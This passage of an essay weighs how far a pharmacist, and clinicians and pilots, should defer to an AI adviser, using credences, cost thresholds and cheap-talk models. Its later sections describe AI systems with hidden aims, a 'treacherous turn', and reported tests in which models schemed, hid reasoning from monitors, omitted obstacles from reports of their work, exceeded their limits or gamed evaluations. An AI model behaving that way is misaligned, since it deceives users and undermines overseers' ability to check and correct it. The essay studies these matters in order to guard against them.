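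A reader who can't follow a proof can rely on a Lean check of it, but only for the statement that the code proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the result may well stand, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct. The pharmacist could make a similar mistake by verifying a dose calculation that used another patient's weight.

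### An order of questioning

Once the pharmacist has told the AI what she thinks, she can't find out in that conversation what it would have answered otherwise. She should therefore start with the questions that reveal least about the answer she hopes for:

1. Write down her own answer and what would change her mind, without showing either to the AI.
2. Open a new conversation, enter the facts and ask whether the combination is safe or dangerous. Repeat this in several new conversations, changing the order of the two words.
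3. Ask for the best evidence for each answer and where she can check it. Someone hoping for either answer could make this request.
4. Check the sources and calculations outside the AI.
5. If a check fails or a fact is missing, supply the correction or the fact alone and ask the AI to redo the assessment.
6. State her own answer and her reasons, and ask what is wrong with them.

The second step also avoids any leading question a technician typed into the original conversation. In an emergency, she may have time only for the fourth step, which is usually the most valuable because it doesn't rely on the AI's account of itself.

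By the sixth step, the AI's agreement is very weak evidence that she is right. If it adopts a user's stated opinion in 80% of the disagreements where it was right and 90% of those where it was wrong, its agreement lowers her credence in "safe" only from 0.77 to 0.75. An objection could be more useful. If the AI replies that the interaction she fears occurs only when the drug is injected, and this patient takes tablets, she can look that up.

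## Believing the AI and acting on its answer

Suppose the pharmacist has finished questioning the AI and still thinks there is a 77% chance that it is right and the combination is safe. Even so, it may be wrong for her to dispense the drugs, because dispensing an unsafe combination would be much worse than withholding a safe one.

### The cost of each mistake

Say that giving a patient a dangerous combination costs 100, in some unit of harm, and that withholding a safe one costs 10, because he goes without a treatment he needs. The expected cost of each act is the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability:

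dispense: 0.23 × 100 = 23

withhold: 0.77 × 10 = 7.7

She should therefore withhold the drugs, even though she believes they are probably safe together.

In general, let *p* be her credence in "safe", *D* the cost of dispensing a dangerous combination and *W* the cost of withholding a safe one. Dispensing has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*D* is less than *pW*, which is the case when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *W*)

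With harms of 100 and 10, the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91. Only the ratio of the harms matters, so she doesn't need exact figures. She needs odds of at least 10 to 1 in favour of "safe" and has 3.35 to 1, so she would need further evidence favouring safety by about 3 to 1 before dispensing. A second AI's "safe" would be enough if its errors were independent of the first's, but not if it shared half of them.

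The track-record argument for always following the AI counts right answers and treats all mistakes alike. Over 10,000 questions, half about safe combinations and half about dangerous ones, counting costs gives a different result:

| Policy | Right decisions | Dangerous combinations dispensed | Safe combinations withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow her own answer | 8,500 | 750 | 750 | 82,500 |
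| Follow the AI | 9,500 | 250 | 250 | 27,500 |
| Dispense only if both answer "safe" | 9,000 | 38 | 962 | about 13,400 |

The last policy leads to twice as many mistakes as following the AI but half as much harm. It also means that nearly one in five patients whose drugs are safe don't get them, which would be unacceptable if going without were more serious. At a credence of 0.77, dispensing becomes the better choice once the harm of withholding a safe combination exceeds about 30.

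### Delay, reversibility and a further check

She can often change how much harm a mistake would do. If the patient can come back tomorrow, the harm from withholding the drugs today might be only 2, and the threshold rises to 0.98. If he is in hospital, where nurses would notice a bad reaction early and could treat it, the harm from dispensing a dangerous combination might be 20 instead of 100. The threshold then falls to 0.67, and she should dispense the drugs and ask the nurses to watch him.

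She can also look for more evidence before deciding. A check that was certain to be right would save her the 7.7 she expects to lose by withholding, so it is worth making if the loss from time and delay is smaller than that. For a call to the prescriber, that loss might be 2. A check that is right 90% of the time on safe and dangerous combinations alike, with errors independent of the others', would reduce her expected loss from 7.7 to about 3.1, so it is worth up to 4.6. A check that is right only 70% of the time is worth nothing here, because even a "safe" result would raise her credence that the combination is safe only to 0.89, and she would still withhold the drugs.

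The AI's answer may therefore matter a great deal even if it doesn't change her immediate decision. If the AI had agreed that the combination was dangerous, her credence in "safe" would be under 1%, and a perfect check would be worth about 0.09. Because the AI answered "safe", the same check is worth more than 80 times as much. She can withhold the drugs and still take the AI's answer into account by phoning to check, but she ignores it if she gives the matter no further thought.

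### Belief and acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) describes how people can reasonably act against what they think is true. Cohen describes belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when you consider it, and acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise when you decide what to do or what else to conclude. You can't believe a claim just by choosing to, but you can choose to accept it, and you can accept it for one purpose and not for another. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent when she plans the trial, whatever she believes.

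The pharmacist could accept, for the purpose of dispensing, that the combination is dangerous while believing that it is probably safe. She doesn't strictly need to, since she can calculate what to do from her credence and how bad each mistake would be. Acceptance is more useful when several people have to act together. A technician packing the drugs needs to hear "treat these as dangerous until I've spoken to the doctor", and a credence of 0.77 would be little help to him.

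The restriction to one purpose prevents later mistakes. If she wrote "dangerous combination" in the patient's record, another pharmacist might later read it as a finding. If she logged the case as an AI error because she had withheld the drugs, she would underestimate the AI in later disagreements. The log should contain what she believed, what she did and, once she knows, which answer was right.

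Other philosophers think that the stakes affect what you may believe, or what you know, as well as how you should act. In an example from Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on when she deposits her pay, she knows that the bank will be open this Saturday. If she has a bill due and almost no money in her account, Stanley holds that she doesn't know this, even though her evidence is the same. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath similarly argue that you are justified in believing something only if it would be rational to act as if it were true.

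Suppose the pharmacist and the AI both answer "safe", so her credence is 0.99. With the original costs, she may dispense the drugs and, on this view, believe they are safe together. If the patient is a baby and a mistake would cost 10,000, the threshold is 0.999. She should then withhold the drugs, and on this view she is no longer justified in believing they are safe together. The view fits the way people talk, since she might well say "I don't know that it's safe" about the baby. But it also means that two pharmacists with the same evidence and skill could differ in what they may believe because one works on a children's ward.

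The dispute matters less than it seems to for someone who reasons with credences. Both sides tell her to withhold the drugs from the baby, and the view that stakes matter is most plausible as a claim about when to treat a question as settled. The stakes should not lower her credence, because the AI is no less accurate when more depends on its answer. If she lowered her credence from 0.77 to 0.5 because an error would be serious, and then multiplied the chance of error by its cost, she would count the seriousness twice and get an expected cost of dispensing of 50 instead of 23.

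### Rules for doctors

A busy pharmacist can't do this arithmetic for every prescription, and her employer may not want to rely on her estimates. The employer can instead set a rule in advance for what staff do when they disagree with the AI. Like the decision of Raz's arbitrator, the rule can settle what staff do without settling what they believe.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) sorts the proposals for medicine into deferring to the AI, overruling it and asking for a second human opinion. It cites Bjerring and Busch for deference, on the ground that a doctor who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with a superior system's. Bjerring and Busch worry about what this would do to patient-centred care, but that worry concerns practice rather than which verdict to believe. Overruling appears mainly in laws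 and guidelines. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. Doctors also need to know when to overrule, and Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines leave this open.

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement" for physicians who use AI systems in diagnosis. If the AI contradicts the physician's diagnosis, she must get a second opinion from another physician. If it confirms her diagnosis, she may go ahead. Two physicians who disagree can give each other reasons until one changes her mind or both see that they need more evidence. Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI system can't take part in such an exchange, because it offers correlations instead of reasons and doesn't respond to the physician's reasons. The physician in charge then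 has to justify rejecting an output that she can't argue with, and she alone is responsible for the result.

Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis and dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think we wouldn't allow the physician simply to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, since he can no longer take responsibility for it. This is plausible as a point about who must answer for the treatment, so the analogy supports a rule about action. But the colleague's death doesn't make his diagnosis any less likely to be right, so the physician still has as much reason to doubt the first diagnosis.

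The pharmacist and the AI disagree on 1,850 questions in 10,000. Suppose the pharmacy follows the rule, and a second pharmacist who is also right 85% of the time settles each disagreement by siding with one of them. If his errors are independent of theirs, the final answers are right 96.5% of the time, compared with 95% for the AI alone. If he is instead wrong on half the questions she gets wrong, the figure falls to 91.8%, and the pharmacy would get more answers right by following the AI. The two pharmacists might do better by exchanging reasons, as Kempt and Nagel intend.

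A simple majority vote also ignores how bad each possible mistake would be. If the AI answers "dangerous" and both pharmacists independently answer "safe", they should be only 63% confident that the drugs are safe. They should still withhold the drugs, even though they outvote the AI two to one.

Kempt and Nagel accept that AI loses much of its appeal under their rule. The physician has to make her own diagnosis first, so the AI doesn't save that work or make up for a shortage of doctors. Where no doctor is available, they think the need for care outweighs the rule. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post about the proposal, they foresee that some physicians will look at the AI's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. The AI's agreement would then not be a check on the diagnosis. One remedy they suggest is a system that responds only after the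 physician has committed to a diagnosis.

### Whether agreement needs a check too

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule requires too little scrutiny of agreement. Two physicians may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, so neither can tell whether the other has confirmed her view until they compare reasons. The same is true of a physician and an AI, except that the AI's reasons are harder to get. A physician who relies on the AI's agreement therefore has to justify doing so as well. Jongsma and Sand argue that if disagreement calls for another physician, agreement does too. The rule would then apply to every case, and the AI would make diagnosis slower than it was before.

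They are right that agreement can mislead, but agreement doesn't necessarily need the same response as disagreement. With independent errors, the pharmacist and the AI are both wrong on 75 of the 8,150 questions on which they agree. A colleague who reviewed all of these would look at about 109 cases for each mistake, whereas every disagreement involves at least one mistake. If the pharmacist were wrong in half the cases where the AI is wrong, 250 of 8,500 agreements would be mistaken, or one in 34. That rate is high enough to justify reviewing a random sample of agreements, which would also let her estimate how many errors she and the AI share, but not calling a colleague every time, unless a mistake would do serious harm.

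### Different kinds of disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues object to all the standard rules, using a case they wrote with clinicians' help. A 75-year-old patient comes to an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lung, and the patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers to withhold them and watch the patient closely. Untreated clots can kill, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and the guidelines don't settle what to do about a clot this small.

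Deferring to PE-TER would discard what Dr Parker has learned by seeing and talking to the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding, while overruling it would discard the patterns it found in the data of similar patients. Pozzi and colleagues point out that overruling a machine can cause harm, as in a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England that seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. A second opinion takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second physician might recommend a third treatment.

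One proposal is to ask first what the disagreement is about. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have used different evidence; for example, PE-TER may have the scan but not have seen the patient. They may have the same evidence and weigh it differently. Or they may differ over values, since both options are cautious but one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. Dr Parker might also settle on a shorter course of blood thinners, which neither had recommended at first.

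These differences affect different parts of the calculation. Missing evidence changes *p*, and the doctor can supply the evidence and ask again. Misjudged evidence also changes *p*, and a second physician can help. A difference over values changes *D* and *W*, and a more accurate AI would not resolve it. The patient is the person to ask how to weigh a bleed against a clot. Asking requires telling the patient something about the disagreement. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, leave open whether doctors should do so, but it is hard to see how doctors could avoid it when the choice depends on the patient's own values.

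Some conflicts are simpler than this because one party has made an error. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) describes three patients in a breast cancer clinic. For one, the physician has copied down the wrong treatment history. For another, the machine has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in someone with no symptoms. For the third, both have worked properly and still reached different diagnoses. In the first two cases, the clinic needs to find the error and go with whichever party didn't make it, and a second opinion about the diagnosis would be a slow way to do that.

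Pozzi and colleagues conclude that medicine shouldn't have one standard protocol for every disagreement with an AI. Their case supports this, but sorting disagreements by type takes time and judgement. A doctor who wants to keep her own answer can usually describe the dispute as one about values. A compromise can also be worse than either recommendation, for example if a short course of a drug is long enough to cause a bleed but too short to deal with the clot. A hospital could reduce these problems with a branching protocol that tells doctors to look for a slip or a malfunction, supply missing facts, ask the patient about values, and call a colleague about any remaining disagreement.

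### Rules for pilots

Pilots sometimes have less than a minute to respond when two sources of advice conflict. Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which detects other aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision is likely. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) states that a single controller in Zurich was handling both planes and a third aircraft from two workstations. His main telephone lines were out of service, and so was the visual alarm that would have warned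 him of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision.

The controller noticed the danger late, and 43 seconds before impact he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun descending and continued, although the copilot twice questioned the descent. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller missed the message because another pilot was calling him. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

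Both crews would probably have survived if they had followed the same source, whether TCAS or the controller. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. The Tupolev's crew had a reason to follow the controller, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Each crew did what one of the available rules required, but the investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

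Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller tells them, unless complying is too dangerous. It reasoned that checking with the controller could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft, and that TCAS makes sense only if all crews comply (*Investigation Report May 2004*, excerpted on a pilots' forum). The delay in the controller's radar was another good reason to put TCAS above him. The Boeing began to descend about two seconds after its TCAS instruction, but his screen couldn't have shown this until some 14 seconds after that.

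The rule has only narrow exceptions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports Eurocontrol's position that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. In its 2004 recommendations, the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction. A crew told to descend towards a mountain may therefore stay level, but not climb. Even when a pilot has good reason to distrust the system, he can't know that the other crew distrust it too, and climbing could take him into their path.

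People also have to keep following a rule when a familiar voice tells them to do something else. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* covers a June 2011 incident over Switzerland in which an Airbus A319 and a business jet came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a forum, the controller's clearance had brought the aircraft close together, and one crew followed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, at first but then went back to the controller's instructions.

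### When to fix the rule in advance

The case for strict obedience is weaker for the pharmacist than for the pilots, because she usually has minutes or hours to decide and nobody is acting on the assumption that she will obey the AI. Coordination can still matter in a pharmacy. Suppose a patient is mistakenly given two prescriptions for the same drug. The prescriber follows the AI's advice and cancels one, while the pharmacist uses her own judgement and cancels the other. Either decision alone would have been right, but together they leave the patient without the drug.

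A fixed rule is also better than case-by-case judgement when people are bad at recognising exceptions, as the record of human overrides suggests they often are. It helps too when a tired or hurried person would be tempted by the easier option. But the rule should reflect how much harm each kind of error does. The pharmacist's version of the pilots' exception would let her withhold a drug that the AI has called safe, but would require another check before she dispensed one that it has called dangerous. Of the simple policies in the table above, this one does the least harm when the two errors are weighted 100 and 10.

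The drawback of always following the AI becomes clear when the system fails. Suppose the pharmacy has adopted this rule, and a software update lowers the AI's accuracy from 95% to 70%. The pharmacist, whose own accuracy is 85%, would now be right in 71% of their disagreements, but she must still give way in all of them, so the pharmacy's accuracy falls to 70%. If a thousand pharmacies use the same system under the same rule, they will all start making the same mistakes on the same day. Pharmacists who relied on their own judgement would also make mistakes, but different ones, and colleagues elsewhere would be more likely to notice.

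A rule like this therefore needs a condition for suspending it. The pharmacy could count disagreements, which doesn't require knowing who was right. When the AI is 95% accurate, it and the pharmacist should disagree on about 18 or 19 questions in 100. After the update, they would disagree on 36, far more than chance would explain. Staff could then stop following the AI until someone found the cause. This works only if the pharmacist keeps recording her own answer before she sees the AI's, even on the many days when the rule doesn't use it.

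## When the AI may be trying to mislead you

Except in the example of the drug company's AI, the calculations so far treat wrong answers as accidents. But a system could give some wrong answers to serve an aim, which it might have picked up in training without anyone intending it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers systems far more capable than any person. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, he proposes that we should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. But a user sees only the system's answers. To conclude that those are also likely to be true, we have to assume that the system reports what it believes or, if it has no beliefs, gives the answer its information best supports.

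A more capable AI is more likely to know the right answer, but not necessarily more likely to report it honestly, since it could also mislead people more effectively. Bostrom recognized this in *Superintelligence*, where he describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way.

### The expert who lies

Human experts have exploited this gap between what they believe and what they tell people. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey objects that preemption would leave people defenceless against experts who use their authority as cover for abuse. According to Jäger's *False Authorities* (2024), her main example is Larry Nassar, a doctor for the US women's gymnastics team who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women and led them to believe his methods were medically appropriate.

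Suppose a patient suspects that what her doctor is doing isn't medicine, and he tells her the procedure is standard. Whether it is standard is a medical question, and he is the authority, so if his word replaces her own reasons, she apparently has to believe him. People who have learned to set their own reasons aside are therefore easier to abuse.

Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* gives two replies in defense of preemption. One is that preemption applies only when you have found out what the authority believes, and you don't learn that from a lie. This is correct but not much help to the patient, who can't tell a lie from a sincere statement just by hearing it.

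The better reply is that she could work out in seconds that the doctor will say the procedure is standard whether he is treating her properly or assaulting her. His saying it therefore gives her no reason to think that he isn't assaulting her. This reasoning requires no medical knowledge, so preemption doesn't stop her from using it.

In Bayesian terms, the doctor's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probability of abuse, which for most doctors is very low. The patient also needs evidence that would be more likely if he were an abuser, such as his insisting that nobody else be in the room. Hexsel allows her to use what she noticed before the doctor reassured her. This answers the objection to preemption, but it also concedes much of Lackey's point, because the patient has to judge the doctor's sincerity for herself before she can defer to him.

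Jäger answers that predatory experts are experts but not genuine authorities. By his definition, an authority must be able to help you reach your epistemic goals and must reliably do so. He allows that AI systems could qualify. An AI that misled its users on one question in a thousand would easily meet his standard of reliability overall. Because he ties authority to a subject matter, he could deny that the AI was an authority on that one question, but its users would still have to find out which question it was.

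### Why a good record may not help

Suppose the pharmacist thinks there is a 5% chance that her AI has a hidden aim. If it does, it gives the wrong answer to any question that matters to the aim and is right 95% of the time on everything else. If it doesn't, it is right 95% of the time on every question. The probability that it is right on a question that would matter to the aim is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.90

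If she answers "dangerous" to such a question and the AI answers "safe", her credence in "safe" should be about 0.62 instead of 0.77. If the chance of a hidden aim is above about 10.5%, the AI's accuracy on the question is below her 85%, so her own answer is more probable than the AI's.

Now suppose the AI answers a thousand routine questions correctly. This is good evidence that it is competent, but an honest system and one with a hidden aim were equally likely to do this, so the chance of a hidden aim stays at 5%.

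An adviser with a hidden aim has a reason to build up a good record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person benefits from earning a reputation for reliability and, in some situations, from later exploiting it. A pharmacist who tests an AI on minor questions for a year, and then relies on it for a major one, would give an AI with a hidden aim the opportunity to do this.

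This argument assumes that a misleading system never gives itself away on a routine question. If it had a 0.3% chance of doing so on each question, it would get through a thousand questions undetected only about 5% of the time. A clean record would then lower the chance of a hidden aim from an initial 5% to about 0.3%. How much she can infer about honesty from the record therefore depends on how often a dishonest system would have given itself away, and a system that can tell when someone is checking would do so less often.

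### What an interested adviser can credibly say

An adviser with its own aim can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from someone who knows more than she does but wants a somewhat different outcome. Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk" because sending a message doesn't directly affect either party's payoff.

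Suppose the right dose of a drug, θ, is somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The AI knows θ exactly. The pharmacist wants to give that dose, while the AI's aim is a dose that is higher by a fixed bias, *b*. If she gives a dose *a*, the losses in the standard version of the model are

pharmacist: (*a* − θ)²

AI: (*a* − θ − *b*)²

Suppose the AI has a bias of 0.1, meaning it wants the pharmacist to give 0.1 more than the right dose. If she took exact figures at face value, the AI would report 0.6 when the right dose was 0.5. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would report 0.7 instead. She can't rely on exact figures, whatever correction she makes.

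She can rely on a vaguer message. Suppose the AI reports "low" when the right dose is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. She responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the right dose is exactly 0.3, the AI's target is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so both messages serve it equally well. When the right dose is lower, "low" serves it better, and when it is higher, "high" does, so the AI gains nothing by lying.

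Dividing the range at 0.5 wouldn't work. She would respond to "low" with 0.25 and to "high" with 0.75. If the right dose was 0.45, the AI's target would be 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so the AI would falsely report "high".

In general, the dividing point for two messages is

1/2 − 2*b*

This is 0.3 when the bias is 0.1, and it reaches 0 when the bias is 0.25. At a bias of 0.25 or more, no message is credible, and the pharmacist should ignore the AI and give 0.5 every time. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the condition for any number of messages. Three would require a bias below 1/12 (about 0.083), so the AI can credibly send at most two when the bias is 0.1. Two messages still reduce the pharmacist's average squared error by 63% compared with always giving 0.5.

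The model makes the strong assumption that the AI knows the truth and chooses its messages strategically. It also assumes that the pharmacist knows the size and direction of the AI's bias, can't check what it reports, can't commit in advance to how she will respond, and gets only one message. In practice, she would rarely know the bias, and a system might mislead her because of a habit it picked up in training rather than by predicting what she will do. The model also always has another stable outcome, in which the AI's messages are meaningless and she ignores them.

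Longer conversations can convey somewhat more. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, describes an example by Krishna and Morgan that also has a bias of 0.1. The AI first reports whether the right dose is above 0.2. If it is, the conversation continues with probability 5/9, and the AI then reports whether the dose is above 0.4. The risk of the conversation ending early discourages the AI from exaggerating in the first message. The pharmacist's average squared error is about 3% lower than with the best single message. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, show that longer exchanges also help for biases from 0.125 to about 0.35, including some for which a single message would be worthless.

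The pharmacist's yes/no question can be worse for her than any of these cases. As Wolitzky notes, if an adviser wants the same action whatever the truth is, nothing it says is informative. An AI whose only aim was to get the drugs dispensed would answer "safe" every time, just as Hexsel's abusive doctor would always say the procedure was standard.

### What tests of AI systems have found

Researchers have repeatedly observed AI systems deceiving people in tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked for covert actions such as withholding or distorting relevant information. Training reduced the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition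 itself made covert actions less common. The improvement may therefore be smaller in real use.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards, the safety reports published with its models, raised the same problem. Transformer reported from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, that the model was much harder to monitor than earlier ones and could keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that it was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. Good behaviour is less reassuring from a system that is harder to monitor and often recognises tests.

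Later that month, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That is a serious fault, but a model can exceed its authority without lying about it, so the decision is only weak evidence that the model would have misled a user.

The next version's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests.

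Anthropic's models have shown a similar trend. Investigators judged from Claude Mythos 5.2's internal state that, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, it had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for this effect.

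*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's figures were 57% and 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in this generation of models as low, and Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company's assessments, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

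Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly worked out what the test was measuring, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers could match tests to real cases only roughly, but the result is a good reason not to assume that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

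Models also differ widely in how often they game a test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives results from the security company Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's result comes from only 25 scenarios, and the model is good at recognising tests, so the low figure could reflect honesty, caution under observation or both.

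None of these results gives the pharmacist a figure to replace the 5%. The tests mostly concern systems that cut corners on a task or misreport what they did, and provide little evidence about systems that lie about drugs to advance an aim. They do suggest that she has more reason to verify an AI's claim that it checked the patient's whole record and found nothing else of concern than to suspect its general statements about pharmacology.

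### Answers she can check and advisers who disagree

The best protection is an answer she can verify without trusting the AI, such as a dose calculation. Most answers can be only partly checked this way. Every trial the AI cites may be real and accurately described, but it may have left out the one that found serious harm. She can ask for the strongest evidence on the other side, or compare the AI's citations with a list of trials from another source. If she knows the AI had access to a relevant trial that it didn't mention, she can treat the omission as a warning.

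When she can't check every answer, she can check some at random, choosing them only after the AI has replied. The AI then can't predict which answers she will check, so it can't mislead her only in the others. If she checks one answer in ten and her checks always detect misleading answers, she has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. If there is only one misleading answer, she has a 10% chance of catching it, so random checks are poor protection against a system that misleads her just once, on an important question.

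A second adviser can also help, depending on its interests. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two biased experts who both know the truth. She gains nothing by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, they never reveal everything when she consults them in turn. In the 1999 version, Krishna and Morgan also find that a pair of extremists is of no value. For example, a pharmacist who doubts an AI from a drug's manufacturer would learn little from another company that profits from the same sales. She might learn more from an insurer that would have to pay for the drug, unless the insurer opposed every expensive treatment regardless of the evidence.

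The pharmacist may do better still by asking each source about something in which it has no stake. Wolitzky explains a result by Marco Battaglini that two advisers can together reveal the whole truth if the question has at least two parts and their biases point in different directions. Suppose a manufacturer's AI is biased only about the dose, and a laboratory's AI only about whether the patient should have a blood test. The pharmacist should then ask the manufacturer's AI about the test and the laboratory's AI about the dose.

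A second AI's agreement is weaker evidence if it might share the first one's hidden aim. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of a hidden aim, her credence in "safe" was 0.62 after she answered "dangerous". Now a second AI, also 95% accurate and with independent ordinary errors, answers "safe" too. If it certainly has no hidden aim, her credence rises to 0.97. If it has the same aim whenever the first does, perhaps because one company trained both, her credence rises only to 0.74. Both figures would be lower if the two AIs shared ordinary errors.

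*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person who knows less than either of them decides which was more truthful and useful. The proposal relies on the idea that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two models that had read a story argued about it before judges who hadn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

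This is encouraging, but the models are now old, and the judges had software to confirm that the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine. A pharmacist may have no such check. If two AIs argue about an unpublished trial, she may have only their word for what it found. She might then pick the more persuasive side, and a capable AI can be persuasive on either. Debate also fails if both systems have the same hidden aim and neither exposes the other. Debate is likely to work best when each side can cite evidence the pharmacist can check.

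### The cost of suspecting an honest system

Suspicion leads to mistakes too. Take 1,000 questions on which a hidden aim might matter. If the AI is honest, the pharmacist gets 950 right by following it and 850 by using her own judgement. If it has a hidden aim, following it gets her none right. With a 5% chance of a hidden aim, following the AI gives her an average of about 902 right answers, about 52 more than ignoring it. She could still reasonably accept a lower average to avoid the risk of being misled on every question, because a shared system would mislead many pharmacies at once.

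A 5% suspicion that the AI has a hidden aim needn't change what she does, though. With the earlier harms of 100 and 10, she needs a credence in "safe" of at least 0.91 to dispense. When she and the AI disagree, her credence is below this whether or not she suspects the AI. When both answer "safe", her credence is 0.99 without the suspicion and 0.98 with it, so she should dispense either way. The chance of a hidden aim would have to reach about 33% before she should withhold drugs they both consider safe. If she demanded independent proof for every patient because of a 5% suspicion, she would delay many safe treatments for little benefit.

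Suspicion can also become impossible to refute if bad behaviour counts against an AI and good behaviour is dismissed because the AI may be hiding its intentions. John Danaher compares Bostrom's defence of the risk from AI to sceptical theism, the view that our failure to see a good reason for some evil is no evidence that God lacks one. Critics of sceptical theism object that it undermines ordinary reasoning from evidence, and a similar problem arises here. A pharmacist who gives good behaviour no weight could never come to trust any AI or, by the same reasoning, her colleagues. She can avoid this by looking for evidence that honest and misleading systems would probably produce at different rates, such as the results of checks that the system couldn't have anticipated.

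As with reference classes, she should decide what she suspects before she sees the AI's answer. A specific suspicion usually affects only some of the answers. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI returns "safe" for every combination that includes a drug sold by the AI's supplier, the likelihood ratio of "safe" falls from 19 to about 9.8 for those combinations. The likelihood ratio of "dangerous" remains 19, since an AI promoting the drug would not give that answer.
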